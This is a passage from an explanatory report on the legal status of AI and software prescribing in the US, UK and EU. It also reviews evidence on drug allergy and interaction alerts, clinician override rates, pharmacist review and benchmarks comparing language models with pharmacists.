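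A product classified as a device can still be sold if FDA clears it, and FDA's existing policies leave some low-risk patient software alone. FDA has also cleared at least one product in which a language model talks to patients about doses. The product, UpDoc, is an app for people with type 2 diabetes, and the law firm McGuireWoods gives its clearance date as December 23, 2025. According to FDA's summary of the decision, the app is limited to prescription use, and a health care provider sets each patient's treatment plan, including the instructions for adjusting insulin. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* reports that the language model only handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

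So software in the United States can lawfully set a patient's dose of a powerful drug if a clinician has chosen the drug and written the plan. The equivalent for Carla would be an app that told her whether her doctor's instructions allowed a second 5 mg tablet today. An app that chose rizatriptan for her would go well beyond what FDA cleared UpDoc to do.

### Approving a prescription medicine

The word "approved" makes section 503(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act relevant. That section requires a prescription for any drug that is not safe to use "except under the supervision of a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". A drug may be unsafe without supervision because of its toxicity, the way people use it, or the "collateral measures" needed to use it safely, such as an examination or a blood test. If a pharmacy dispenses such a drug without a valid prescription,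 the drug counts as *misbranded*, and selling a misbranded drug is a crime, as the consumer group Public Citizen points out in its discussion of Utah.

Federal law determines which drugs need a practitioner, and the states license the practitioners. Utah's pilots involve both areas of law. According to Zinsmaster, Utah made exceptions to its laws on professional licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing for Doctronic, the company with the first renewals agreement.

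Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026 that such exceptions don't make the programme lawful under federal law. Gerke, who teaches law at the University of Illinois, told the university that a state can waive its own rules, but that the waiver doesn't automatically make an unproven medical technology lawful federally. Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* quotes her on the two branches of the argument.

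If the software is a medical device, FDA would normally have to review it before anyone used it, even in a pilot. Gerke says it does not appear to have had that review. In a passage that Public Citizen quotes, the journal article concludes that the software "should probably be considered a device".

The other branch concerns the word "practitioner". Section 503(b) allows a pharmacy to refill a prescription only if the prescriber has authorised it, and Gerke reads "practitioner licensed by law" as plainly meaning a licensed human. On that reading, a renewal authorised only by software is not valid.

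The Utah Office of AI Policy, which negotiates the agreements for the state, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the agreements apply strictly to Utah's own practice laws and rules and don't interfere with the FDA's authority over drugs, software and devices. Utah and Gerke therefore agree that the state can't waive federal law, but they disagree about whether the pilots break it.

Utah has a substantive answer to the practitioner question, which is that the practitioner is a person. Every prescription goes out under the licence of a human physician, who is the prescriber of record. The office says that a physician approves each refill "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". It also says that an agreement does not license an AI company to practise a regulated profession. Utah could have argued instead that a state can license software, which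 would then be a "practitioner licensed by law".

American doctors already authorise some treatment in advance for patients they will never meet, by signing standing orders under which nurses and pharmacists give vaccines, or supply the overdose antidote naloxone, to anyone who meets stated criteria. If the law allows this, it might also allow a protocol that software applies to refills.

But a licensed professional normally applies a standing order, and can notice when the person at the counter doesn't fit it. Utah's later phase has no such person on the prescribing side, although the refill still goes to a pharmacist. And if a name on a protocol is enough, one willing physician could "supervise" prescriptions for a million strangers, which is far from what the word usually means. Public Citizen says it is unclear whether "practitioner" can apply to a nonhuman entity, and that Congress or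 the courts may have to decide. Even if they decided that it cannot, Utah could argue that its physicians are the practitioners.

The office's reply on devices is weaker. The office says it coordinates with federal partners, but that doesn't establish whether the software needs clearance. The exemption for decision support also seems a poor fit, because it requires a professional who can review the basis for a recommendation before deciding. In the later phase, by design, no physician reviews the individual refill beforehand. The pharmacist does receive the software's output, but as a prescription to fill.

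FDA could resolve much of this but so far hasn't. Zinsmaster reported in February 2026 that the agency had declined to comment on the programme, saying the issue fell outside its purview. Gerke told Technology Networks that what is happening might be a violation, but that FDA has not taken enforcement action. Companies and pharmacies may be able to rely on the agency's restraint for years, but it does not change the statute, and a later commissioner could take a different view.

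The law lets Carla's doctor authorise several refills in the original prescription, so she can collect her tablets for many months without any prescriber looking at her case again. The legal difficulty starts when those refills run out and a person or an AI system has to authorise more.

### The bill that would let software prescribe

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), a bill in Congress, would add artificial intelligence and machine learning technology to the practitioners that section 503(b) recognises. As MobiHealthNews explains, the change would cover only technology that a state statute authorises and that FDA has approved, cleared or authorised under the device laws or the rules for emergency use.

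The bill would help AI prescribers in general but might not cover those now operating in Utah. If Gerke is right that Doctronic's software has had no FDA review, the software would fail the federal condition. It might also fail the state condition, because the Utah statute lets an office make temporary exceptions to rules, and a court might not read that as authorising software to prescribe.

The bill's official title states that it would "clarify" that AI can qualify as a practitioner, which suggests that the law may already allow it. Gerke, however, describes the bill as changing the law. The title of an unenacted bill is not enough to settle the question.

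Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill on January 7, 2025, and the House referred it to its Committee on Energy and Commerce. In late August 2026, Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, still listed that referral as the latest action. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

Several states are discussing programmes like Utah's, while others have acted to limit AI in health care, according to Zinsmaster. A state can forbid AI prescribing on its own, because a prescriber needs the state's permission, but if it wants to allow AI prescribing, it can remove only its own obstacles.

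### A questionnaire in place of a prescriber

FDA can also decide that a drug no longer needs a clinician's check, which avoids the argument about who counts as a practitioner. Until recently the agency could do this only if buyers could choose and use the drug properly from the label alone. Its rule on an *additional condition for nonprescription use* (ACNU) now lets a company add a step that the buyer must complete, such as a questionnaire, where the label isn't enough.

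FDA illustrates the rule with a hypothetical medicine, Drug X. Anyone who wants it must answer questions on a secure website run by the manufacturer. The software, not the buyer, calculates the risk of a serious side effect and determines whether the buyer may purchase the drug. A practitioner could make the same assessment, but in FDA's view technology can now make it without a practitioner in certain cases.

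The legal reasoning depends on "collateral measures", the steps needed to use a drug safely. FDA's examples of measures a layperson can't carry out include taking a proper history, examining the patient, ordering tests and making a diagnosis. A drug has to stay on prescription if its safe use depends on a practitioner doing these things. But if software can do whatever is necessary, the statute's test no longer requires a practitioner, and FDA may approve the drug for sale without one. The software is then a condition of the sale and doesn't prescribe the drug.

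Many of the roughly 200 comments on the proposed rule discussed pharmacists, and many of those asked FDA to require a consultation with one before each sale. FDA refused, saying that a consultation that wasn't needed for safe use would only restrict access. It also said it expected shops and websites to sell these products much as they sell other non-prescription medicines.

Under the current text, FDA requires the manufacturer to submit a separate application with data showing that the extra condition is necessary and how it affects buyers' choices or use. The manufacturer must also specify what a buyer has to do or answer to pass. That is easy for a fixed questionnaire but would be much harder for a language model that phrased each conversation differently, unless, as in UpDoc, the model was used only for the conversation and the decision followed fixed rules.

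For rizatriptan, the questionnaire would have to establish that the buyer has migraine, ask about heart disease, and identify people who, like Carla, take propranolol. The company would need to show that the questionnaire screened out the few buyers at risk, not just that it was accurate on average. If the company succeeded, the rule would allow a prescription version and an ACNU version of the drug to be sold at the same time.

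The rule has limits that matter for a general headache assistant. Each condition applies to one product, so the software only has to determine whether that drug suits the buyer, not which treatment is best for the headache. A person with medication-overuse headache could fail one company's questionnaire and then try another's. FDA also does not intend to revisit non-prescription drugs it has already approved, so Ben can still buy ibuprofen without answering any questions.

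FDA set the rule to take effect on January 27, 2025, but postponed it to May 27 after the new president ordered a freeze on pending regulations. The rule is now part of the federal code, but in July 2026 FDA still reported on its website that no drugs with an ACNU had been approved. A consultant told RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, that AstraZeneca had completed the key studies for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin and was, or would probably be, the first to apply.

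The political mood favours more such applications. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA to drop 2-study requirement, eyes broader OTC access* reported in February 2026 that FDA Commissioner Marty Makary wanted every drug sold over the counter unless it is unsafe, addictive or requires monitoring. In November 2025, Congress had passed a law to simplify the process of switching drugs from prescription to non-prescription sale, including partial and conditional switches.

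### Britain and the European Union

Besides pharmacy medicines, British law recognises *general sale* medicines, which any shop can sell, and *prescription-only medicines*, which need a prescription from a doctor or another professional with the legal power to prescribe. The class can depend on the pack size as well as the drug. For example, paracetamol is a general sale medicine in small packs and a pharmacy medicine in packs of 32.

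The line between advice and prescribing varies by country. Sumatriptan, a close relative of rizatriptan, needs a prescription in the United States, but British pharmacies have sold it without one since 2006, in packs of two 50 mg tablets, to adults with an established pattern of migraine. If software recommended sumatriptan to Carla in London, she could ask for it at a pharmacy counter, and the pharmacist would still decide whether to sell it. Sumatriptan doesn't have rizatriptan's interaction with propranolol, but angina would rule it out too.

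British law lists the professions that may prescribe prescription-only medicines, and software isn't among them. The law also allows *patient group directions*, which are written instructions that let certain registered professionals supply a medicine to any patient who meets the criteria, without an individual prescription. These resemble the protocols in Utah, except that a named professional must apply the instructions to each patient and can't delegate this.

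EU law has the same basic division. Its medicines directive requires a prescription, which it defines as issued by a qualified professional, for drugs that are likely to be dangerous without medical supervision. Member states classify many medicines themselves, and their classifications differ. German pharmacies, for example, sell some triptans without a prescription.

Unlike American law, European device law has no general exemption for software that advises professionals. In a 2017 ruling on a French dispute, the EU's Court of Justice held that hospital software used by doctors was a medical device because it used patients' data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. Software that warns about taking ibuprofen with apixaban can therefore fall under EU device law whether the pharmacist or Ben sees the warning.

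## What do allergy and interaction checks catch, and what do they miss?

The software in the French case compares each new prescription with the patient's recorded allergies and current medicines, and warns the doctor about conflicts. Hospitals have automated this check for more than two decades. Software that chose a headache medicine on its own would need the same check. Almost all the evidence on how well the check works comes from places where a clinician reads the warning and can dismiss it.

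### How a check runs

For a request like Ben's, the software goes through five steps:

1. Translate the product into its active ingredients. A brand name becomes "ibuprofen", and a cold remedy may become three separate drugs.
2. Look up the groups to which each ingredient belongs.
3. Compare the ingredients and groups with the patient's recorded allergies, then with the medicines the patient takes.
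4. Grade any match by how much harm it could do.
5. Act on the grade: do nothing, show a note, interrupt with a warning, or block the order.

The third step is harder for allergies than it sounds. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes how the system at a large Alabama hospital handles this step. The system looks for an exact match between the new drug and the recorded one, for a drug of the same class (such as codeine for a patient with a morphine allergy), and for *cross-sensitivity*, where drugs from different classes might provoke the same reaction.

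Ben asked for ibuprofen and his record lists an aspirin allergy, so there is no exact match. Whether there is a class match depends on how the drugs are grouped. Abu Esba, Alhoraibi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeled NSAID hypersensitivity and the risk of opioid prescribing*, use a list that groups painkillers by chemical structure. It puts ibuprofen and naproxen together and aspirin in a different group. Software that relied on those groups would warn about naproxen for someone allergic to ibuprofen, but would let Ben have ibuprofen. He needs a cross-sensitivity rule that groups these drugs by the enzymes they block. That rule shouldn't cover everything on the list, because the list includes paracetamol, the one painkiller he has left.

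The interaction half of the check is simpler, because any reasonable table of dangerous pairs includes anticoagulants such as apixaban with NSAIDs.

The allergy rule works only if somebody recorded the reaction in a form the software can use. The table shows what a simple check would do with five versions of Ben's record, leaving the apixaban aside.

| How the reaction appears in the record | Result when Ben asks for ibuprofen |
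| --- | --- |
| Allergy coded as aspirin, reaction coded as wheeze | Match, graded severe |
| Allergy coded as aspirin, reaction left blank | Match, but a wheeze looks the same as an upset stomach |
| "Asprin, chesty" typed into a comment box | No match |
| A sentence in an old hospital letter | No match |
| No entry | No match |

In the last three versions, the check gives the same result as it would for a man who has taken aspirin for years without trouble. The software should therefore treat Ben's allergies as unknown if the allergy box contains unreadable text, or if it is blank and nobody has confirmed that he has none, and should ask him before going further.

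Missing data can also produce false warnings. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot randomised trial of alerts for apixaban and a similar anticoagulant, 16 of 243 alerts (6.6%) were false because the data were incomplete. These errors are easy to count because clinicians see the alerts and complain, but when missing data stop an alert from appearing, clinicians see nothing to report.

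### How often do clinicians dismiss the warnings?

Clinicians dismiss most alerts. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested alerts about prescribing NSAIDs with the anticoagulant warfarin. They attributed the modest results of earlier systems to how little clinicians responded. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. At the Alabama hospital in 2023, prescribers overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts the system produced for 9,111 patients. The rate was 98.7% when the new drug was exactly the one in the allergy list, and 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

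Dismissing an alert isn't necessarily a mistake. In most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors judged whether a sample of overrides had been appropriate. In the studies that reported a separate figure for allergy alerts, they judged 83% to 100% of overrides appropriate. For interaction alerts, the figure ranged from 0% to 84%. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) is towards the upper end of that range, with 68.2% of overrides judged appropriate in US primary care. Each study had its own criteria, which probably explains some of the spread. All five studies that looked at harm found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

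These figures suggest that clinicians are usually right to dismiss an allergy alert and quite often wrong to dismiss an interaction alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, suggests otherwise for allergies. Clinicians there overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, and reviewers most often objected to the allergy overrides. The reviewers assessed only 307 alerts, so the study is little more than a reason for caution about the general pattern.

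Prescribers may stop reading allergy alerts because so many are for drugs the patient has already received. This was true of 70% of the alerts in the Alabama data, and in 52% the patient had received the drug after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues conclude that between 52% and 70% of the alerts were potentially safe to suppress. They inferred that patients who had been given a drug had tolerated it, without checking each chart for a reaction, so the true share may be lower. Doctors at the hospital also told the researchers informally that they expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason from the menu to get past them.

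Alerts still seem to do some good. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. The proportion was lower in randomised trials (8 of 13) than in weaker designs (50 of 56), and most studies failed the review's quality criteria. Only about one in seven studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those studies found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter stay in intensive care.

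### How accurate is an allergy record?

An allergy entry usually records something a patient once told a staff member. Copaescu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Define and Manage Low-Risk Drug Allergy Labels* that clinicians seldom verify these entries, which persist for years. Some entries record side effects, such as nausea, rather than allergies.

Researchers know most about penicillin allergy. Formal testing confirms fewer than 5% of reported penicillin allergies, according to *Risk of Self-Reported Penicillin Allergy Despite Removal of Penicillin Allergy Label*. In an Australian group of 622 patients described in *Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling*, 9% tested positive. Even a frightening reaction is often a poor guide to whether someone is still allergic if it happened long ago. Le, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Amoxicillin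 Direct Oral Challenge in Hospitalized Patients With High-Risk Allergic Reactions*, gave amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, to 169 inpatients who had had hives, swelling, breathlessness or anaphylaxis at least ten years earlier. Of these, 94.1% tolerated it, and the rest had mild reactions.

Those numbers should not be applied to Ben. Copaescu and colleagues report that 79% to 86% of people with an NSAID allergy on record tolerate NSAIDs when allergists test them, but those studies excluded people whose history suggested *NSAID-exacerbated respiratory disease*, a condition in which people with asthma, inflamed sinuses and nasal polyps get acute breathing trouble from these drugs. Among people whose earlier reaction fits that pattern, 86% to 100% react again. The reliability of an "NSAID allergy" entry therefore depends on the kind of reaction and whether the patient has asthma.

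For people with aspirin-induced asthma, changing to another NSAID hardly helps. In *Systematic review of prevalence of aspirin induced asthma*, 98% of them also reacted to ibuprofen and 100% to naproxen, at doses sold without a prescription. Only 7% reacted to paracetamol. Copaescu and colleagues also say that paracetamol rarely causes reactions, but they mean at less than 1 g a day, and a single full dose is 1 g. For Ben, that may justify a smaller dose of paracetamol as well as the question about past use, but not a block.

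"Wheeze" is therefore the most useful word in Ben's record, and many records lack that kind of detail. When Abu Esba and colleagues reviewed the charts of 319 patients with a recorded NSAID reaction at a hospital in Riyadh, they could not classify 57% of the patients, mainly because the charts had too little detail about what the symptoms were and when they began. Software could not have classified those patients from the same charts either, although it could have asked them for the missing details.

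Some sensitivities are not in any record because the patient hasn't discovered them. According to *Rhinosinusitis* (2025), 5.5% to 12.4% of people with asthma have the aspirin-sensitive form, and 21% of those learn of it only when they take a test dose. Among 1,000 people with asthma, that is about 12 to 26 whose sensitivity would not show up in an allergy list or in an honest answer to "are you allergic to anything?" A cautious program would ask about asthma and nasal polyps before offering anyone ibuprofen, and would prefer paracetamol if the answer was yes.

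### The trial that ended early

If clinicians ignore warnings, the obvious remedy is a hard stop, which blocks the order. Brian Strom's group at the University of Pennsylvania tested a nearly hard stop on prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The combination makes bleeding much more likely, and Strom called it one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter".

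According to Penn Medicine, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to the hospitals' existing arrangement, which relied on pharmacists to intervene, or to a "nearly hard stop". The nearly hard stop blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By this measure, 57.2% of alerts succeeded with the nearly hard stop and 13.5% without it.

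The university's ethics board nevertheless stopped the trial after six months. Four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had waited for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reported that the delays lasted up to three days. None of the four patients was harmed. The board had at first rejected the study because the block seemed so certain to work that leaving the control group without it would be unethical.

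Four delays out of 194 alerts is about 2%, but with so few delays the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The trial also measured orders, not bleeds, so it can't show whether the block prevented more harm than it caused. It does show that a correct rule about a pair of drugs can be wrong for a particular patient. Strom said that about 300 patients a year at two of the university's hospitals still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

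A hard stop on ibuprofen is easier to defend, because nobody's life depends on getting it for a headache and trials haven't shown that it works better than paracetamol. The warfarin trial is a stronger reason for caution about hard stops on medicines that have no easy substitute.

### When nobody reads the warning

Ben probably can't judge whether a warning about anticoagulants is sound, so the software can't just show him one and let him click "continue". Without a clinician, the software has to respond to each warning by blocking the medicine, asking a further question or escalating the request.

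The old alert rules would be unworkable if every alert blocked an order. If the Alabama hospital had turned its 2023 allergy alerts into hard stops, it would have refused all 101,492 orders, including the 100,418 that prescribers let through. If it had escalated the alerts to clinicians, they would have had as many to review as before. People asking for headache tablets are healthier than hospital inpatients and would set off far fewer alerts, but a designer would still have to limit the rules to those that justify a refusal.

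Software can take over part of what clinicians do when they dismiss an alert. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the two most common reasons for dismissing one were that the patient had tolerated the drug before and that the clinician would monitor the patient. A program can ask about tolerance, but it has to ask whether Ben has taken ibuprofen *since* the aspirin made him wheeze, because tablets he took before then prove little. Monitoring requires somebody to contact the patient later and act on the answer, so the software can't use it as a reason to go ahead unless the service has arranged that.

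When no clinician checks the choice, a false alarm becomes a refusal. Suppose 1,000 people with an NSAID allergy on record, and no history of breathing trouble, ask for ibuprofen. If the results from allergy clinics apply to them, a strict block would refuse between 790 and 860 people who could have taken it safely. For most headaches this does little harm, because they can take paracetamol instead. But they can still buy ibuprofen in a shop, so the system needs to explain the refusal and offer an alternative.

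Refusing people one drug can also lead them to take a worse one. In the Riyadh study, 58.3% of patients with a recorded NSAID reaction received an opioid, compared with 45.4% of patients with a recorded penicillin reaction. The groups may have differed in how much pain they had, so the allergy label may not be the cause. But greater opioid use is a plausible result of ruling out all NSAIDs for people who would mostly tolerate them.

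Carla can take rizatriptan with propranolol, but only at the 5 mg dose, so the interaction rule has to include the dose. Blocking the combination would deny her a treatment she is entitled to, and a warning wouldn't help because no clinician would be there to read it. If her existing prescription is for 10 mg, the software should escalate, since the safe dose differs from what her doctor ordered.

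### Fixed rules or a language model?

Fixed rules are easy to inspect and rerun, but they only work on coded entries. A rule about aspirin will miss an allergy entered as "asprin, chesty" unless a person or program first converts those words into a coded allergy and a coded reaction.

A language model is good at this. It can recognise the misspelling, suspect that "chesty" means a reaction in the airways, and ask Ben whether he had trouble breathing. The case for letting it make the final decision is much weaker. In *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the best of eight models chose the safe drug in only 38% of simulated interaction cases. Guessing among the three options would have scored 33%. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But even a much better score would not make a model's answers predictable.

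It therefore makes sense to divide the work as the UpDoc diabetes app does, with the model handling the conversation and fixed rules making the decision. The patient should confirm the facts before the rules are applied. The model could flag a concern that the rules don't cover, which would lead to a question or an escalation, but it should not be able to override the rules when they block a medicine.

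Even under that last restriction, a patient whose recorded "allergy" was only nausea can be spared a pointless refusal. Once the model has coded the reaction as nausea and the patient has confirmed it, a fixed rule can treat nausea differently from wheezing. Nausea and vomiting together made up about 31% of the recorded reactions behind the overridden alerts in Alabama. A model allowed to judge from the whole chart might also prevent pointless refusals in cases that nobody thought to write a rule for. The restriction loses only that benefit, and those are the cases where a clinician's opinion is worth having.

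If the model left Ben's wheeze out of the facts it collected, the apixaban rule would still block the ibuprofen, but no other rule would block it for someone with the same wheeze who wasn't taking an anticoagulant.

### What a pharmacy record leaves out

How much the software must ask the patient depends on which records it can open. Doctronic's renewals software in Utah can work from a Surescripts record, which lists the prescriptions pharmacies have filled for a patient. In a memorandum of May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether to also require access to the patient's full medical record. The table applies the office's comparison of these two kinds of record to Ben and Carla.

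| Fact | Pharmacy fill record | Full medical record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben takes apixaban | Yes, if a pharmacy supplied it | Yes, if it is up to date |
| Aspirin made Ben wheeze | No | Yes, if someone wrote it down |
| How well Ben's kidneys work | No | Recent blood tests |
| Carla's blood pressure | No | Readings from clinic visits |
| Why Carla takes propranolol | No | Usually, in her diagnoses or notes |
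| A specialist has told Carla to stop rizatriptan | No; the prescription still looks active | Yes, in the notes of the visit |
| Either of them buys ibuprofen at a supermarket | No | Rarely |

If a fill record shows that a patient collected a drug once and never again, that may be a sign of a bad reaction, but people also stop because of cost or because they got better. Ben's fill record would be enough to run the interaction check but not the allergy check.

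The office set out three options. The strictest would let the software renew a prescription only if it could retrieve the full record or the patient accepted a free video or phone appointment with one of the company's clinicians. The loosest would change nothing. The office recommended the middle option, which requires the company to encourage the patient to do one of these things on the first or second visit, and to record the reason if the patient declines.

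One reason was that the formulary of about 190 drugs already leaves out those that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the full record would add only modest safety. The office supported this by pointing out that a physician reviews every renewal in the first phase. But that doesn't help decide what the software needs in the later phase, when a physician no longer reviews every renewal.

It also argued that ordinary renewals often happen without a full record. Pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone, telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and covering doctors work through queues of refill requests with little review of each one. A strict requirement would hold the software to a higher standard than any of them, and could shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of adults in Utah by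 one estimate. But the memorandum concedes that the comparison is incomplete. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, a local pharmacist may remember them, and a patient's history matters most for long-term conditions.

The office's remaining reason for keeping the pilot running was to learn how safe these renewals are in ordinary use, which nobody yet knows, and why patients refuse to share their records. That is a reasonable aim for a pilot, but it means that some patients take on a risk partly so that the state can measure it.

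For the riskiest drugs, the office moved much closer to the strict option. It proposed that patients on apixaban see a physician around day 90 and have current laboratory results on file before the software releases a refill. Before every refill, the software would also have to ask about bleeding, planned procedures, and whether the patient has recently started an NSAID or aspirin. If the patient answered yes to any of these questions, the request would go to a physician.

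## What does a pharmacist's review add?

Every renewal that software authorises in Utah still goes to a pharmacy, where a pharmacist decides whether to dispense the medicine. If pharmacists reliably caught mistakes, a physician's earlier review would matter much less.

A pharmacist checks a prescription for wrong doses, duplicates, interactions and allergies. If something seems wrong, the pharmacist can question the patient, ring the prescriber or refuse to supply the medicine. When handing over the medicine, the pharmacist can also tell patients how to take it and which symptoms mean they should stop taking it.

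### What the law requires

*Comparing the Medicaid Prospective Drug Utilization Review Program Cost Savings Methods* explains that the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 gave US states until January 1993 to set up programmes for reviewing drug use. These programmes cover people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. *Prospective drug review*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a review before a pharmacy fills each Medicaid prescription and lists seven kinds of problem to look for. The right-hand column gives examples for headache.

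| Problem | Headache example |
| --- | --- |
| Two drugs that do the same job | Paracetamol tablets plus a butalbital product that contains paracetamol |
| A drug that the patient's illness rules out | Rizatriptan for someone with angina |
| An interaction | Ibuprofen with apixaban |
| A wrong dose | More than 30 mg of rizatriptan a day |
| A course that is too long or too short | Months of daily naproxen for an occasional headache |
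| An allergy | Ibuprofen for someone who wheezed after aspirin |
| Overuse or misuse | Rizatriptan on 15 days a month |

Pharmacists must also offer to counsel the patient, and must make a reasonable effort to keep a profile of the patient's illnesses, allergies and medicines. That profile could include Ben's wheeze. But the patient may decline the counselling, and the pharmacist may offer it by phone if meeting in person isn't practical.

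The review also involves less human checking than its name suggests. The Illinois Administrative Code's *Title 89*, for example, requires a pharmacist to ensure that the review took place, so a computer could do the screening. The pharmacist then sees alerts much like those that prescribers mostly dismiss.

A British pharmacist who sells sumatriptan without a prescription has a harder job, because there may be no prescriber's decision to check and the pharmacist has to ask the questions about migraine and angina.

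### What pharmacists catch

Pharmacists find errors when they review prescriptions. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2008 study of a children's hospital where pharmacists found at least one prescribing error in 81% of discharge prescriptions. The study covered only one hospital, though, and many prescribing errors would not have harmed anyone.

Better evidence on requests like Ben's comes from France. *Pharmaceutical interventions in self-medication* (Bedhomme, Pradeleix and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,366 cases from 201 pharmacies in which staff intervened after somebody asked for a medicine without a prescription. Pain was the most common complaint, and ibuprofen was the drug most often involved. In 781 cases, the patient had a condition or allergy that ruled out the medicine. Another 158 cases involved an interaction. Ibuprofen was involved in 50 of those,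 mostly in patients taking an anticoagulant such as apixaban. Staff sent 38.1% of all the patients to a doctor, and more than 90% of customers accepted what the pharmacist proposed.

Staff found 95.2% of the problems by talking to the customer. The pharmaceutical record, which lists the medicines a patient has received over the past 12 months, helped in only 3.2% of cases. Software can also ask customers questions. But the study counted only the requests that led to an intervention, so it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the same pharmacies missed.

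A pharmacist can also warn Ben when he collects his apixaban, long before he has a headache. *An Evaluation of Oral Anticoagulant Safety Indicators by England's Community Pharmacies* reports two audits covering 245,719 patients on anticoagulants. Pharmacy teams gave 39,922 reminders to check with a professional before taking non-prescription medicines, herbal products or supplements, about one for every six patients. Between the audits, the share of patients who were also prescribed an antiplatelet drug, such as low-dose aspirin, fell from 4.6% to 4%. The audits had no comparison group, so the pharmacies may not have caused the fall.

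### What happens at an ordinary counter

Researchers learn what pharmacists miss by sending people to pose as customers. Langer and Kunow (2022) tested almost exactly this request in *The Quality of Counseling for Headache OTC Medications in German Community Pharmacies*. Eight people made 168 visits to the 42 pharmacies in Potsdam, saying that they, or a partner, needed something for a headache. If staff asked, they said the headache was mild and the patient had no other illness.

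Staff could earn nine points, six for questions and three for advice, and the median score was three. They asked about other illnesses in 53% of visits and about regular medicines in 40%. They sold a medicine in all 168 visits, and in 101 it was ibuprofen. Ibuprofen was reasonable for the invented patient, but in 100 visits nobody asked about regular medicines, the question that would have revealed Ben's apixaban most directly. The scoring form had no item for allergies. Pharmacists did no better than other staff, giving above-average counselling in 18 of 89 visits, compared with 16 of 72 for other staff.

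Ben would probably have done worse, because he asks for ibuprofen by name. Langer and Kunow had planned for their visitors to request paracetamol, but staff gave so little advice during practice visits that the researchers changed the script. In *Using the Simulated Patient Methodology to Assess Paracetamol-Related Counselling for Headache*, Horvat, Koder and Kos (2012) also found that counselling in Slovenia was better when the customer described a symptom than when the customer named a product.

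In *Pharmacist-led responses to headache and insomnia symptoms*, Mohammadi, Torshizi and colleagues (2026) gave Iranian pharmacists a more dangerous case. A student told 100 of them that his brother had a headache. He revealed only if asked that his brother had fallen off a bicycle and hit his head two weeks earlier. The right response was to send the brother to a doctor. Twenty-nine pharmacists referred him for medical care or a scan at the first stage, 58 recommended painkillers, and none asked about allergies.

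Only 18 of the 100 pharmacists asked about a head injury, but 15 of those 18 then referred him, so most who learned the relevant fact knew what to do with it. Mohammadi and colleagues also cite an Iranian trial of an app that guides pharmacists through minor complaints. In its headache scenario, the pharmacists' median score rose from 5.5 to 21 out of 28 when they used the app. It may therefore be more useful for software to prompt pharmacists to ask the right questions than for pharmacists to approve software's answers.

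*Evaluation of community pharmacists’ knowledge and real-world practices in drug interaction management* (Alhazmi, Alghuthmi and colleagues, 2026) compared what pharmacists in Saudi Arabia knew with what they did. It surveyed 356 pharmacists about interactions, including ibuprofen with the diuretic furosemide, and between 63% and 69% gave the right answer for each of four dangerous pairs. The researchers then made 134 unannounced visits to pharmacies and asked for both drugs in one of these pairs. About 15% of pharmacists recognised the interaction, and most visits lasted less than a minute.

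These customers had no doctor's order, or at least didn't need one for some of the drugs. In 2016, the *Chicago Tribune* tested what pharmacies do when customers have a prescription. A physician wrote prescriptions for dangerous pairs of drugs, and 15 reporters took them to 255 pharmacies in and around Illinois, according to CJR's *How The Chicago Tribune used ‘rock-solid science’ to shake up pharmacies* (2017). One pair was an antibiotic and the migraine drug ergotamine, according to The People's Pharmacy's *Is Your Pharmacist Dispensing Deadly Drug Combinations?*

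Staff gave no adequate warning in 52% of the pharmacies. ProPublica's *The Breakthrough Uncovering Danger at the Pharmacy Counter* reports a failure rate of almost a third at Walgreens and 63% at CVS, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Chicago pharmacies often sell risky drug combinations without warning customers* gives 72% for independent pharmacies. The large chains promised extra training for 123,000 staff, so American pharmacies may do better now. But the Saudi visits, made in late 2025, suggest that the problem is current and also occurs outside the United States.

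### Pharmacists against language models

In December 2025, Yang and colleagues published RxBench, a benchmark that compares language models with pharmacists at reviewing prescriptions. Twenty-seven pharmacists from three hospitals had two hours to answer 100 questions without reference books. The researchers gave the same questions to 18 models. The pharmacist scores below are averages for the three professional grades.

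| Task | Pharmacists | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51 questions with one right answer | 83% to 90% correct | 94% (Grok 4) |
| 10 questions with several right answers | 20% to 23% correct | 80% (Qwen3-235B) |
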